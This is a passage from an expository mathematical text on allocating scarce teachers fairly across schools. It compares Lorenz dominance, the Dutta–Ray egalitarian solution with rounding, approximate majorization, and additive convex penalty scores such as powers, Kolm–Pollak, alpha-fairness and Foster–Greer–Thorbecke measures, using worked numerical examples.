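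Mishra and colleagues illustrate this with seven schools that each lack five teachers. Five teachers can move, and their current schools can spare them all. Teacher 1 accepts schools 1 and 2, teachers 2 and 3 accept schools 1 to 5, teacher 4 accepts only school 6, and teacher 5 accepts schools 6 and 7. Some of the groups compare as follows.

| Group | Total deficit | Most teachers it can receive | Unavoidable deficit | Average per school |
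|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schools 1 to 5 | 25 | 3 | 22 | 4.4 |
| Schools 3 to 5 | 15 | 2 | 13 | 4.33 |
| All seven | 35 | 5 | 30 | 4.29 |
| Schools 6 and 7 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Schools 1 and 2 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3.5 |

Schools 1 to 5 have the highest average unavoidable deficit of any group, so each gets a deficit of 4.4. In the second round, adding school 6 alone would raise the unavoidable deficit by 3, adding school 7 alone would raise it by 4, and adding both would raise it by 8, or 4 per school. School 7 alone therefore ties with the pair, and either choice ends with deficits of 4 at schools 6 and 7.

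No other plan has a smaller tail sum than the algorithm's at any point. Under any plan, schools 1 to 5 keep a combined deficit of at least 22, so the five largest deficits add up to at least 22. All seven add up to at least 30. The algorithm's tail sums meet both limits exactly, rising in a straight line to 22 in steps of 4.4 and then in another to 30 in steps of 4. A rival plan's tail sums rise in steps that never grow, because each step adds the next-largest deficit. They therefore cannot dip below either line, since they are on or above it at both ends.

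The same argument works for any number of groups because the averages never increase from one round to the next. If the second group had a higher average than the first, the two combined would also have had a higher average than the first alone, and would have been chosen in the first round instead.

### Limits on groups of schools

Megiddo showed that if the office can split teachers, it can reach any combination of deficits that leaves no school worse off than before and leaves every group with at least its unavoidable deficit. The teachers' individual lists then affect which deficits are reachable only by setting these limits on groups.

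The limits are supermodular. This means that adding a school to a larger group raises the unavoidable deficit by at least as much as adding it to a smaller group within the larger one. In symbols, if A is contained in B and school d is in neither, then

w(B ∪ {d}) − w(B) ≥ w(A ∪ {d}) − w(A).

This happens because the schools compete for the same teachers. School 6 alone could receive teachers 4 and 5, so its unavoidable deficit is 3. But adding school 6 to a group containing only school 7 raises the group's unavoidable deficit by 4, from 4 to 8, because teacher 5 can help only one of the two schools.

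Supermodularity guarantees that the algorithm never assigns a group of schools less than its unavoidable deficit. Any group can be split into the schools that the algorithm settled in the first round and those it settled in the second. The first-round part keeps at least its unavoidable deficit, because each of its schools received the highest average of any group. The second-round part keeps at least as much as it would add to the unavoidable deficit of all the first-round schools, because the algorithm chose the highest rise per school. By supermodularity, that is at least what it would add to the first-round part alone. Together the two parts therefore keep at least the whole group's unavoidable deficit. The same argument applies to further rounds. Without supermodularity, settling the worst group first could make the later deficits too low to achieve.

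Game theorists call this structure a convex game, in which a player adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. Dutta and Ray compared only divisions that distribute the whole total, which here means plans that fill as many posts as possible. Mishra and colleagues show that the algorithm's plan also dominates plans that fill fewer.

### Rounding to whole teachers

Deficits of 4.4 would require the office to send 0.6 of a teacher to each of five schools. Rounding each deficit to the nearest whole number gives 4 at all five, but that would take five teachers and only three are available. To keep the total at 22, the office must leave two schools at 5 and three at 4, but it cannot choose the two schools arbitrarily. If schools 1 and 2 stay at 5, schools 3, 4 and 5 need one teacher each, but only teachers 2 and 3 accept those schools, so teacher 1 could not be placed.

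Mishra and colleagues instead leave schools 1 and 5 with a deficit of 5. Teacher 1 goes to school 2, and teachers 2 and 3 go to schools 3 and 4. Of the ten possible pairs of schools to leave at 5, only schools 1 and 2 fail. The other nine all give the same sorted deficits, (5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4).

In general, a suitable rounding is a flow through a network that runs from surplus schools through teachers to deficit schools. Mishra and colleagues add an endpoint to this network for each group that the algorithm formed. Its capacity is the number of teachers the group receives in the fractional solution, which is always a whole number even though the individual schools' shares may not be. Each school's fractional share may be rounded up or down. The fractional solution fills this network completely. By a standard theorem, some maximum flow uses only whole numbers when all the capacities and bounds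 are whole numbers, so a feasible rounding always exists. Ordinary maximum-flow algorithms can find one quickly even for large problems.

The rounded plan still dominates every other plan that uses whole teachers. Each group keeps its total, so the tail sums still meet the limits at the boundaries between groups. Within a group, the deficits take at most two neighbouring values, say 5 and 4. As we add up each plan's deficits from the largest down, the difference between a rival plan's tail sum and the rounded plan's cannot shrink while the rival's next deficit is 5 or more, and cannot grow once it is 4 or less. The difference is therefore smallest at one end of the group, where it is never negative. If two groups have averages between the same two whole numbers, they count as one group in the proof.

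Dominance in whole numbers was known before Mishra and colleagues presented it as a novel feature of their result. *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part II* (2018) proves that, under whole-number supermodular limits and a fixed total, some whole-number vector is always at least as equal as every other. According to *Egalitarian solution for games with discrete side payment* (2020), experts had known this since at least 1995, although its origin is hard to trace. The teacher paper's contribution is to recognize this structure in a practical problem and to reach the solution by rounding the Megiddo–Dutta–Ray deficits.

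The theorem also holds when the office can move teachers between surplus schools, which can let it fill more posts. Suppose two schools can spare one teacher each and a third lacks two. Two teachers at the second school would move to the third, but the only teacher willing to leave the first school would move only to the second. Under the basic rules, the office can fill one post. If it can also move teachers between surplus schools, it can fill both by sending the first school's teacher to the second and both of the second school's willing teachers to the third. A dominant plan also exists when teachers are qualified for different subjects and the office counts a deficit for each subject at each school.

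Teachers might try to influence the outcome by misreporting which schools they accept. Mishra and colleagues assume that a teacher likes all acceptable schools equally, prefers any of them to staying, and prefers staying to any other move. If the office breaks ties between dominant plans by a fixed order, a teacher whom it would leave in place cannot gain by lying. Suppose a false list got the teacher to an acceptable school. The resulting plan was already feasible under the honest list, and the plan that left the teacher in place is feasible under the false one. Each plan must then be at least as good as the other, so the fixed order would have chosen the same plan both times. The argument would work for any fixed complete ranking of deficit vectors, not only for Lorenz dominance.

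### Finding a dominant option by squares

If a dominant option exists, the office can find it by minimizing the sum of squared deficits. Let x be the dominant vector and y any other available one, both sorted from largest to smallest. Then

Σyᵢ² − Σxᵢ² = 2Σxᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) + Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)².

Setting xₙ₊₁ = 0 and regrouping the first sum on the right gives

Σxᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) = Σ(xₖ − xₖ₊₁)(Tₖ(y) − Tₖ(x)).

Neither factor is negative, because x is sorted and no tail sum of x exceeds the corresponding tail sum of y. The sum of squares of y therefore exceeds that of x by at least Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ)², which is positive unless the two vectors have the same sorted entries. In the seven-school example, the dominant vector has a sum of squares of 130. Sending both teachers 1 and 2 to school 2 would leave (5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3), which has a sum of squares of 132.

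For whole-number vectors with a fixed total and supermodular limits, *Decreasing Minimization on M-convex Sets* (2020) points to a simple search. The office starts from any plan that fills the most posts and keeps shifting one unit of deficit from one school to another as long as a feasible shift lowers the sum of squares. When no such shift remains, the sum of squares is at its minimum. One shift may involve reassigning several teachers.

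An option can have the smallest sum of squares without dominating the others. If only P and Q are available, Q has the smaller sum, but neither dominates the other. To test whether an option dominates, the office has to find the smallest attainable tail sum for each k and check that the option attains all of them.

### Problems without a dominant option

Mishra and colleagues also give an example in which no dominant option exists. Two schools may have any whole-number deficits a and b for which 2a + b is at least 30. The smallest possible total is 15, from (15, 0), and the smallest possible maximum is 10, from (10, 10). The tail sums are 15 and 15 for (15, 0), and 10 and 20 for (10, 10). An option that dominated both would need a first tail sum of at most 10 and a total of at most 15, and no feasible pair meets both conditions.

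The lower limits on group totals are supermodular in this example, but they do not describe the feasible options. Either deficit could be zero on its own, and the total can't fall below 15, so the limits are 0, 0 and 15. These limits would also permit (0, 15), which is infeasible because 2a + b is only 15. The group totals are not enough because removing one vacancy at the first school adds two at the second. In the teacher model, by contrast, sending a teacher to one school instead of another exchanges vacancies one for one.

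One-for-one exchange does not always guarantee a dominant option either. *Discrete Decreasing Minimization, Part I* (2018) describes a problem in which the options must satisfy two systems of supermodular limits at once, although either system alone would have a dominant option. Comparing the worst deficits first selects (3, 3, 3, 0), but minimizing the sum of squares selects (2, 2, 4, 1). Their tail sums are 3, 6, 9, 9 and 4, 6, 8, 9, which cross, so neither option dominates the other.

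A dominant option can also arise by accident, because a perfectly equal option dominates all others with the same total, whatever the constraints look like. Schoot Uiterkamp (2022) therefore set a harder test in *A characterization of simultaneous optimization, majorization, and (bi)submodular polyhedra*. A dominant option must still exist after adding any fixed amounts to the individual entries, and after measuring each entry relative to any positive size, with larger sizes counting for more. The only closed, bounded and convex sets that pass are those defined by a fixed total and supermodular limits on groups. According to Schoot Uiterkamp, this explains why planners usually face trade-offs even between objectives that all favour equality.

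When the office adjusts for school size, there may be no dominant option. Suppose schools with 100 and 300 pupils must share two vacancies. The office compares vacancies per hundred pupils, with one entry for each hundred. One vacancy at each school gives (1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and two at the large school give (2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 0). The tail sums are 1, 4/3, 5/3, 2 and 2/3, 4/3, 2, 2, so neither dominates. If the office could split a vacancy, it could equalize the shortage per hundred pupils by leaving half a vacancy at the small school and one and a half at the large one. The theorem about whole teachers therefore holds for vacancies per school but not per pupil.

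### Coming close on every tail sum

When no option dominates, one may still come close. Goel and Meyerson (2004), in *Simultaneous Optimization via Approximate Majorization for Concave Profits or Convex Costs*, call an option globally α-balanced if, for every k, its tail sum is at most α times the smallest tail sum among all the options, so dominance is the case α = 1.

With the constraint 2a + b ≥ 30, the smallest attainable tail sums are 10 for the larger deficit and 15 for the total. The option (15, 0) exceeds the first minimum by 50%, and (10, 10) exceeds the second by a third. The option (12, 6) has tail sums of 12 and 18, each 20% above its minimum. No other option has a smaller worst excess. In this example, (12, 6) also minimizes the sum of squares.

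A bound on the tail sums also bounds many other measures. *Simultaneously Approximating All Norms for Massively Parallel Correlation Clustering* (2024) proves that an option within a factor α of the minimum on every tail sum is also within a factor α of the minimum for every monotone symmetric norm. These norms ignore the order of the deficits, never fall when a deficit grows, double when all deficits double, and never give the sum of two vectors a higher value than the two vectors' values added together. The total, the largest deficit and the square root of the sum of squares all qualify. On any of these measures, (12, 6) is at most 20% above the minimum. When α is close to 1, the choice of measure therefore matters little.

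Steeper penalties require a different guarantee, because the sum of tenth powers is about three times as large for (12, 6) as for (10, 10). Goel and Meyerson therefore divide the deficits by α before applying the penalty. Dividing (12, 6) by 1.2 gives (10, 5), and no feasible option has a lower penalty than (10, 5) under any increasing convex function. Their condition on tail sums holds exactly when this guarantee holds for every symmetric, increasing convex penalty function that is zero when there are no deficits.

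As *Adaptive Sampling for Minimum-Norm $k$-Clustering* (2026) recalls, it is enough to check a number of tail sums that grows only logarithmically with n, with a small loss of accuracy. The sum of the 2k largest deficits is never more than twice the sum of the k largest, so checking k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on determines the other sums to within a factor of two. A finer selection of k reduces this error.

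In *Fair welfare maximization*, Goel, Meyerson and Weber (2008) turned the idea into an index for goods, called the fairness ratio. For each k, they divide the amount that the k worst-off people receive by the largest amount that any allocation could give its k worst-off people. The fairness ratio is the smallest of these fractions. The allocation achieves at least that fraction of the maximum welfare under every symmetric, increasing and concave welfare function that is zero when nobody receives anything.

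In one of their examples, three farmers share a unit of water. A third of the water sent to the first farmer arrives, two thirds of the water sent to the second, and all of the water sent to the third. The worst-off farmer could get at most 2/11, the two worst-off together at most 2/5, and all three together at most 1. The fairest allocation delivers 10/81, 12/81 and 33/81, which makes each of these three sums about 68% of its maximum. Giving all the water to the third farmer would deliver the most in total but have a fairness ratio of zero.

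If the average of any two feasible allocations is also feasible, the best fairness ratio cannot be very low. Goel and colleagues divide the highest attainable average by the highest attainable minimum, and show that the best ratio falls at most in proportion to the logarithm of the result. Their proof averages a few allocations, each good for a different range of k. An average of m allocations gives the worst-off people at least 1/m of what any one of those allocations would give them.

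This reasoning does not carry over to deficits. Averaging a tiny deficit with a huge one can leave a deficit many times the tiny one. Goel and Meyerson use a facility-placement problem to show that α can grow without limit. In a version with round numbers, two villages of 50 people each are 1 km apart, one more person lives 10 km from both, and the authorities can open two clinics. Putting a clinic in each village leaves a total distance of 10 km, all of it for the distant person. Putting one clinic in a village and the other beside the distant person leaves nobody more than 1 km from a clinic, but the total is 50 km. The first plan has ten times the smallest possible maximum, and the second has five times the smallest possible total. With more villagers and a more distant outlier, both factors grow.

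Better guarantees exist for some problems of sharing a burden. Goel and Meyerson prove that α need never exceed 2 when jobs of different lengths are assigned to machines and each job can run on only some machines, taking the same time on each. If jobs can be split, a dominant assignment exists. Rounding it to whole jobs adds at most one job to each machine, so the sum of the k largest loads grows by at most the combined length of the k longest jobs. Any assignment of whole jobs has a kth tail sum at least that large, since the machines running those k jobs carry at least their combined length. Each tail sum after rounding is therefore at most twice the smallest possible with whole jobs. Teachers are like jobs of equal length, for which rounding can preserve dominance exactly.

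When a job's length depends on the machine, no fixed factor works for all problems. In *Simpler and Better Algorithms for Minimum-Norm Load Balancing*, Chakrabarty and Swamy (2019) instead compare each assignment with the best one possible for the same problem. If some assignment achieves a factor α on all monotone symmetric norms, their algorithm finds one that achieves roughly 4α. Their earlier method guaranteed about 38α.

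Choosing the option with the smallest α gives the office a complete rule, but the rule can change its ranking of two options when a third becomes available. With only P and Q available, the smallest attainable tail sums are 5, 8, 10 and 12. P exceeds these by at most 25% and Q by at most 20%, so the rule selects Q. Adding the option (4, 4, 4, 4) lowers the smallest attainable maximum from 5 to 4. P's largest excess is still 25%, but Q's rises to 50%. The new option's largest excess is a third, because its total is 16 and the smallest attainable total is 12. The rule now selects P.

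## The view that deficits should be scored by a sum of convex penalties

Unlike the rule that picks the smallest α, an additive score judges each option on its own. It assigns each deficit a penalty g, using the same convex increasing function at every school, and adds up the penalties:

V(x) = g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ).

V is a potential, a single number computed from the whole deficit vector, and the office picks the option with the lowest V. If the penalty is the square of the deficit, P = (5, 5, 1, 1) scores 52 and Q = (6, 2, 2, 2) scores 48, so the office prefers Q to P.

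The Hardy–Littlewood–Pólya theorem and its extension to unequal totals guarantee that V never contradicts a Lorenz ranking. V also ranks every pair of deficit vectors, so an office that uses squared penalties cannot move from R = (5, 4, 2, 1) to Q and then to P, as Lorenz dominance alone would allow.

### Separability

Suppose two reassignments differ only in the shortages they leave at schools A and B. The penalties at all the other schools are the same in both sums, so the office can compare the reassignments without knowing them. This property is called separability. If one reassignment leaves A and B short by 6 and 5 teachers and the other leaves them short by 10 and 0, the sums of squares are 61 and 100, so the first is better however many teachers a third school lacks.

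Some scores respect every transfer but lack this property. *Hunter's positivity theorem and random vector norms* (Bouthat, Chávez and Garcia, 2024) studies a family of polynomials whose second member is half the sum of squares plus half the square of the total. It gives 91 for (6, 5, 0) and 100 for (10, 0, 0), so the first plan is better. But if the third school lacks ten teachers under both plans, the scores become 301 for (6, 5, 10) and 300 for (10, 0, 10), and the order reverses even though the plans still differ only in the first two schools.

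Around 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, with three or more entries, any continuous and complete ranking that is separable for every group of entries can be represented as a sum of one function per entry. If the ranking also does not depend on which school has which deficit, the functions can all be the same. If it respects transfers as well, that common function must be convex. Rejecting the sum of convex penalties therefore means giving up one of these conditions. The Lorenz ranking is incomplete, and weighting deficits by rank violates separability.

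### Convexity and transfers

A Schur-convex function never falls when a vector becomes more unequal. Issai Schur introduced these functions in 1923, according to *An infinite dimensional version of the Schur convexity property and applications*. Every symmetric, convex function of the deficit vector is Schur-convex, whether or not it is a sum of separate penalties. A function is symmetric if reordering the entries does not change its value, and convex if its value at an average of two vectors is never more than the average of its values at the two.

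The proof needs only a single transfer, because a chain of transfers connects any two vectors that majorization ranks. Each transfer averages a vector with a reordering of itself. With y = (6, 3, 2, 1) and y′ = (3, 6, 2, 1), for example, ⅔y + ⅓y′ is (5, 4, 2, 1). If f is convex, then

f(5, 4, 2, 1) ≤ ⅔ f(y) + ⅓ f(y′) = f(y),

where the last step uses symmetry. The same holds for every other transfer, so f never rises along the chain. An additive score is symmetric because it uses the same penalty at every school, and convex because a sum of convex functions is convex.

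A Schur-convex function need not be convex. Bouthat and colleagues give the example (x + y)³, which no transfer can change because it depends only on the total, but which is not convex where the total is negative. *Convex Graph Invariants* (2010) states that the functions that are both convex and Schur-convex are exactly the symmetric convex functions.

For smooth functions there is a quicker check. The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the marginal weight of school i, the rate at which the score rises as that school's deficit grows. The Schur–Ostrowski test says that a symmetric function with continuous partial derivatives is Schur-convex exactly when

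(xᵢ − xⱼ)(∂f/∂xᵢ − ∂f/∂xⱼ) ≥ 0

for every pair of schools and every deficit vector. In words, the school with the larger deficit must have at least as large a marginal weight.

Bouthat and colleagues prove this by rewriting f in terms of tail sums. In a sorted vector, the k-th deficit is Tₖ − Tₖ₋₁, so raising Tₖ slightly while holding the other tail sums fixed increases the k-th deficit and reduces the next one by the same amount. This changes f at the rate ∂f/∂xₖ − ∂f/∂xₖ₊₁. If none of these differences is negative, f cannot fall as the tail sums rise. Raising the last tail sum only increases the smallest deficit, so when totals can differ, f must also never fall as a deficit grows.

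For an additive score, the marginal weight of school i is g′(xᵢ), so the score passes the test exactly when the slope of g never falls, that is, when g is convex. A square-root penalty fails because it scores (2, 2) at 2.83 and (4, 0) at 2, so an office using it would concentrate the shortage in one school. The polynomial from the last subsection passes because its marginal weight at each school is that school's deficit plus the total deficit. It is not separable, since the ratio of the weights at A and B changes with the deficits at other schools.

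### Why the penalty should be strictly convex

An office that uses a convex penalty can still choose a dominated option. For example, an official who counts only the vacancies beyond two at each school scores both (6, 4, 3, 1) and (5, 5, 3, 1) as 7. The second dominates the first, but the official has no reason to prefer it based on the score.

A strictly convex penalty removes such ties because its slope always rises, so every transfer that brings the two schools' deficits closer together lowers the score. *Principal Bit Analysis* (2021) describes the sum as strictly Schur-convex, meaning that it is strictly larger for the less equal of two vectors unless they are reorderings of each other. If the totals differ, reaching the dominating vector also involves reducing some deficits outright. These reductions lower the score too, because a strictly convex penalty that never falls must rise everywhere.

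Let x be an available option with the lowest score. Then x is undominated, because any available option that strictly dominated it would have a lower score. The score need not be additive, because *Commutation principles for optimization problems involving strictly Schur-convex functions* (2025) extends strict Schur-convexity to all symmetric, strictly convex functions. Two options can tie, as (5, 5, 3, 1) and (6, 4, 2, 2) do when the score is the sum of squares, but neither can strictly dominate the other.

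### Powers and exchange rates

The simplest strictly convex penalties are powers of the deficit, xᵖ with p greater than 1. At p = 1 the score is the total deficit, and as p grows the largest deficit comes to outweigh all the others. Taking the p-th root of the sum gives the p-norm, which ranks options the same way. The ranking of P and Q reverses between p = 3 and p = 4.

| Penalty | P = (5, 5, 1, 1) | Q = (6, 2, 2, 2) | Lower score | Weight at 6 ÷ weight at 2 |
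|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 52 | 48 | Q | 3 |
| Cube | 252 | 240 | Q | 9 |
| Fourth power | 1252 | 1344 | P | 27 |

The last column shows what the choice of exponent implies. The marginal weight of a deficit x is pxᵖ⁻¹, so a small reduction at a school lacking 6 counts 3ᵖ⁻¹ times as much as the same reduction at a school lacking 2. An official who chooses fourth powers is therefore willing to give up a little under 27 units of relief at the second school for one unit at the first, at least for small amounts. Many people who would accept "fourth powers" as a technical setting might hesitate to accept that trade.

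Comparing the vacancies one by one shows why the ranking reverses. Going from Q to P removes a sixth vacancy and two second ones, and adds a third, a fourth and a fifth. With squares, the removed vacancies contribute 11 + 3 + 3 = 17 to the score and the added ones contribute 5 + 7 + 9 = 21, so the change raises the score. With fourth powers, the sums are 701 and 609, so the change lowers it. The two sums are equal at an exponent of about 3.47. Q has the lower score for every exponent between 1 and that value, and P for every exponent above it.

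Powers are justified if multiplying every deficit by the same factor should never change the ranking. The exchange rate between two schools can then depend only on the ratio of their deficits, and powers are the only smooth increasing penalties with that property, apart from a constant added to the penalty or a change in its scale. For example, an office that uses squares will get the same ranking whether it counts full posts or half posts.

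However, a ranking by sums of powers depends on where zero is. If the government raised every school's target by two teachers, P would become (7, 7, 3, 3) and Q would become (8, 4, 4, 4). Their fourth powers add up to 4964 and 4864, so Q would now be better, even though every school's deficit rose by the same amount in both plans.

### Exponentials and the Kolm measure

Under an exponential penalty wˣ, each further vacancy adds w times as much penalty as the one before, so the exchange rate depends on the gap between two deficits, not their ratio. Schools with 6 and 2 vacancies have an exchange rate of w⁴, as do schools with 16 and 12. With w = 2, P scores 68 and Q scores 76. The order reverses when w falls below about 1.52.

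Raising every target by the same number multiplies every exponential score by the same factor, so the ranking cannot change. But the ranking now depends on the unit of measurement. At w = 1.4, Q is better if the office counts full posts. If it counts half posts and keeps w at 1.4, P becomes (10, 10, 2, 2) and Q becomes (12, 4, 4, 4), and P is better.

Economists usually report the exponential score in the units of the deficit itself. With β for the natural logarithm of w, the Kolm–Pollak equally distributed equivalent is

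K(x) = (1/β) ln[(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ))/n].

This is the deficit that would give the same score as the actual vector if every school had it. It equals the mean plus a penalty for inequality. *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location* (Horton, Logan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the distances people travel to a shop or a polling place. The paper sets β to an inequality-aversion parameter, typically between 0.5 and 2, times the sum of the distances divided by the sum of their squares, so that the choice of parameter does not depend on the unit of distance.

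In one of their examples, four people travel an average of 100 units. If the distances are 50, 75, 125 and 150, the equally distributed equivalent is 106.7 at an inequality aversion of 1 and 112.7 at 2. If one person travels 400 units and the others don't travel, the equivalent is 142.9 at an aversion of 1 and 190.9 at 2. At an aversion of 50, it reaches 389, close to the maximum distance of 400.

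The ranking of P and Q reverses within the usual range of aversion. The scaling factor is 12/52 for P and 12/48 for Q, so the office should use one value for both, say 0.24, to apply the same penalty to each. At an aversion of 1, P is then equivalent to a shortage of 3.46 at every school and Q to a shortage of 3.41, so Q ranks better. At an aversion of 2, the figures are 3.84 and 3.87, so P ranks better. The two tie at an aversion of about 1.75.

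Horton and colleagues also show how much an additive score can reduce computation. In their basic model each residential area uses exactly one facility, so they can compute the exponential of every possible distance in advance and then solve the familiar problem of minimizing a total. They did this for the largest American cities, including New York, where the problem has over 200 million yes-or-no variables. Rank weights do not allow this shortcut, because the weight on one person's distance depends on everyone else's.

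The penalty has to apply to each person's deficit before any averaging. Suppose half of an area's 100 residents travel 1 unit and the other half travel 100. Averaging their distances first gives 50.5, which hides the inequality within the area. Applying the exponential penalty to each distance first gives an equivalent distance of 62.39. An education office that averaged deficits by district before squaring them would make the same mistake.

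### Atkinson's index and alpha-fairness

Atkinson's index of inequality is based on a sum of scores for individual incomes, where a larger total is better. An income y scores y¹⁻ᶿ/(1 − θ), or its logarithm when θ = 1, where θ is the aversion to inequality. The index is one minus the ratio of the equally distributed equivalent income to the mean income. An index of 0.3 means that 70% of the total income, divided equally, would be as good as the actual distribution. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) explain in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy* that Atkinson arrived at power functions by requiring the index to stay the same when all incomes are rescaled. They add that the function expresses a social planner's preferences about incomes, so it need not describe how much anyone enjoys their money.

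Putting deficits into this formula would reward inequality. At θ = 1 the equivalent is the geometric mean, which is 5 for (5, 5) and 3 for (9, 1). The lower figure correctly means that the unequal vector is worse when the values are incomes, but an office trying to make deficits small would read it as better. For this reason, Horton and colleagues reject the Atkinson measure for travel distances. The natural counterpart for deficits uses an exponent above 1. With an exponent of 2, the equivalent is 5 for (5, 5) and 6.4 for (9, 1).

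Engineers call the same family of functions alpha-fairness, with α in place of θ, and use it to divide bandwidth and time traffic signals. When α = 0, the score is the total. As α grows without limit, the score comes to favour the allocation that leaves the worst-off party with the most. According to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020), a unit for party i counts (uⱼ/uᵢ)ᵅ times as much as a unit for party j, where u is what each party has. *Network iso-elasticity and weighted α-fairness* (2012) connects the family to a scaling property of communication networks, much as Atkinson connected it to rescaled incomes.

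The office could apply alpha-fairness to the teachers that schools have instead of those they lack. If every school should have ten, P leaves them with 5, 5, 9 and 9 and Q with 4, 8, 8 and 8. At α = 1 the plan with the larger product is better, so Q is better, by 2048 to 2025. At α = 2 the plan with the smaller sum of reciprocals is better, so P is better, by 0.622 to 0.625. The ranking also depends on the target. If every school should have seven teachers, the same deficits leave 2, 2, 6 and 6 under P and 1, 5, 5 and 5 under Q, and P is already better at α = 1, by 144 to 125. Exponentials avoid this problem because they give the same ranking whether the office counts teachers present or teachers missing.

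Some theorists have tried to justify a particular α by argument. The case α = 1, known as proportional fairness, coincides with John Nash's solution for how two bargainers should divide a gain. But *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* points out that the axiomatic derivation assumes that nobody can compare one party's benefit with another's. An office deciding which school needs a teacher most makes that comparison. *An Axiomatic Theory of Fairness* (2009) derives a wider family from five axioms, with alpha-fairness as a special case, and gives a sense in which a larger α is fairer. It does not settle how much of the total to give up for more fairness.

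### The Foster–Greer–Thorbecke poverty measure

The school problem most closely resembles the measurement of poverty. *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 1984) defines a measure based on shortfalls below a poverty line z. A poor person with income y has a gap of (z − y)/z and contributes that gap raised to the power α. Everyone else contributes zero, and the measure is the average contribution across the whole population. With α = 0 it is the fraction of people who are poor, with α = 1 the average gap, and with α = 2 the average squared gap. Doubling someone's gap multiplies that person's contribution by 2ᵅ.

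The retrospective *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010) matches the exponent α to the principles the measure satisfies. For α above 0, the measure rises whenever a poor person loses income. For α above 1, it also rises when a poor person gives income to a less poor one. For α above 2, a transfer among the poorest counts for more than the same transfer among the less poor. The fraction of people who are poor does not satisfy even the first principle. A government that wanted to reduce this fraction cheaply would help those just below the poverty line and ignore the rest.

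The measure's form was chosen to make it separable. In 1976 Sen had proposed a poverty index that weights each gap by the person's rank among the poor. Sudhir Anand used it to study poverty in Malaysia, but found that it did not break down by region and had to go back to counting the poor. Thorbecke, who had been advising the Kenyan government on food poverty, also doubted the rank weights. Greer drafted a thesis proposal that instead weighted each gap by itself, which squares it.

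A country's measure is then the population-weighted average of its regions' measures. If poverty falls in one region and stays the same in the others, national poverty must fall, provided nobody moves between regions. Foster and colleagues call this subgroup consistency and note that Sen's index can violate it. A ministry that leaves teacher transfers to its districts would want this property too, since without it a district could improve its own score and worsen the national one.

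If the office likewise divides each deficit by the school's target, squaring greatly increases the effect of school size. Five missing teachers out of seven give a squared gap of 0.51, a hundred times the squared gap for five out of seventy.

Summing penalties and averaging them rank options the same way when every option involves the same schools, but the rankings can differ when the number of schools changes. Foster and colleagues report that the share of people in Sub-Saharan Africa living on less than $1.25 a day fell from 53.4% in 1981 to 50.9% in 2005, while their number rose from 212 million to 388 million. They also discuss Ravi Kanbur and Diganta Mukherjee's objection that measured poverty falls when poor people die early. Similarly, an office could lower both the sum and the average by closing its worst-staffed school, so it should keep that school's pupils in the calculation.

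### Using the score to choose an action

Suppose the deficits are now (6, 2, 2, 2), and the office can either fill one post at the first school, leaving (5, 2, 2, 2), or one at each of the other three, leaving (6, 1, 1, 1). The tail sums are 5, 7, 9, 11 and 6, 7, 8, 9, so Lorenz dominance does not rank the two results. The second action leaves a smaller total deficit, 9 rather than 11, but the first leaves a smaller sum of squares, 37 rather than 39.

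The marginal weights alone are not enough to compare the two actions. With squared penalties, the weights are 12 for the first school and 4 for each of the others, so filling one post at the first school appears to tie with filling one at each of the other three. But the marginal weight falls as a post is filled, so the weights overstate the benefit of both actions. Filling one of the first school's six vacancies lowers the score by 11, and filling one of the two vacancies at another school lowers it by 3. The weights therefore overstate the benefit of the first action by 1 and that of the second by 3.

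The error nearly disappears for small changes. Suppose the office could offer only a tenth of a post, either at the first school or at each of the other three. The weights would predict a gain of 1.20 for both options, and the actual gains would be 1.19 and 1.17. Marginal weights are a good guide when each step is small and the office updates them after each step, but it should compare the full scores when it moves whole teachers.

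The exponent affects the choice because the office gives up three posts to gain one. The second action is better for exponents below about 1.84, and the first is better above that. If the office had one teacher to place at any of the four schools, the school lacking 6 would be the best choice under every strictly convex penalty.

### The choice of penalty function

The main objection to additive scores is that the arguments for them don't determine which convex function to use. Squares, fourth powers and exponentials all satisfy the transfer and separability conditions, but they do not all rank P and Q the same way. In a survey of fairness criteria, *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2021) comment that it is unclear how to interpret the parameter α in practice. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing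 a Class of Convex Fairness*, warn that different fairness measures can lead to remarkably different decisions. An official who wanted P could search for a penalty that selects it and then present the choice as the result of a calculation.

One reply is to ask people for the exchange rate before they see the options. The economist Arthur Okun asked a similar question in 1975, when he imagined moving money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket and asked how much leakage one would tolerate. The office could ask how many posts at schools lacking 2 are worth one post at a school lacking 6. If the answer is five, and the office treats it as a ratio of marginal weights, the exponent is about 2.5 and Q is better. The office must then use the same answer in every later comparison, which makes it harder to tailor the penalty to a favoured school.

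A single answer may not be enough to choose between P and Q. They tie at an exchange rate of about 15 if the penalty is a power and about 5.4 if it is an exponential, so an official who answers ten would choose Q with one family and P with the other. A second question could show which family fits the official's views better. For schools lacking 6 and 4, the power that fits the first answer implies a rate of 2.3, and the exponential implies 3.2. The harder problem is that different people will give different answers, and the office would still need a reason to adopt one person's rate.

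Averaging their penalties does not solve this, because the result depends on how one scales the functions. Suppose one official uses squares and another uses fourth powers. If both penalties equal 1 at a deficit of 1, the combined scores are 1304 for P and 1392 for Q, so P is better. If both equal 1 at a deficit of 6, the scores are 2.41 for P and 2.37 for Q, so Q is better.

The other reply is to report the whole range of functions for which a choice holds. The office can say that Q is acceptable to anyone who uses a power between 1 and 3.4, without picking a power itself. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) describes how raising α moves the chosen allocation from the one with the largest total towards the one that is best for the worst-off party, so a planner could show the alternatives in between. Poverty researchers do something similar with the poverty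 line. In the World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a comparison is robust if it holds at every line in the relevant range.

An office that admits a wider range of penalties ranks fewer pairs. If it admits every increasing convex penalty, it returns to the Lorenz ranking, which leaves P and Q unranked.

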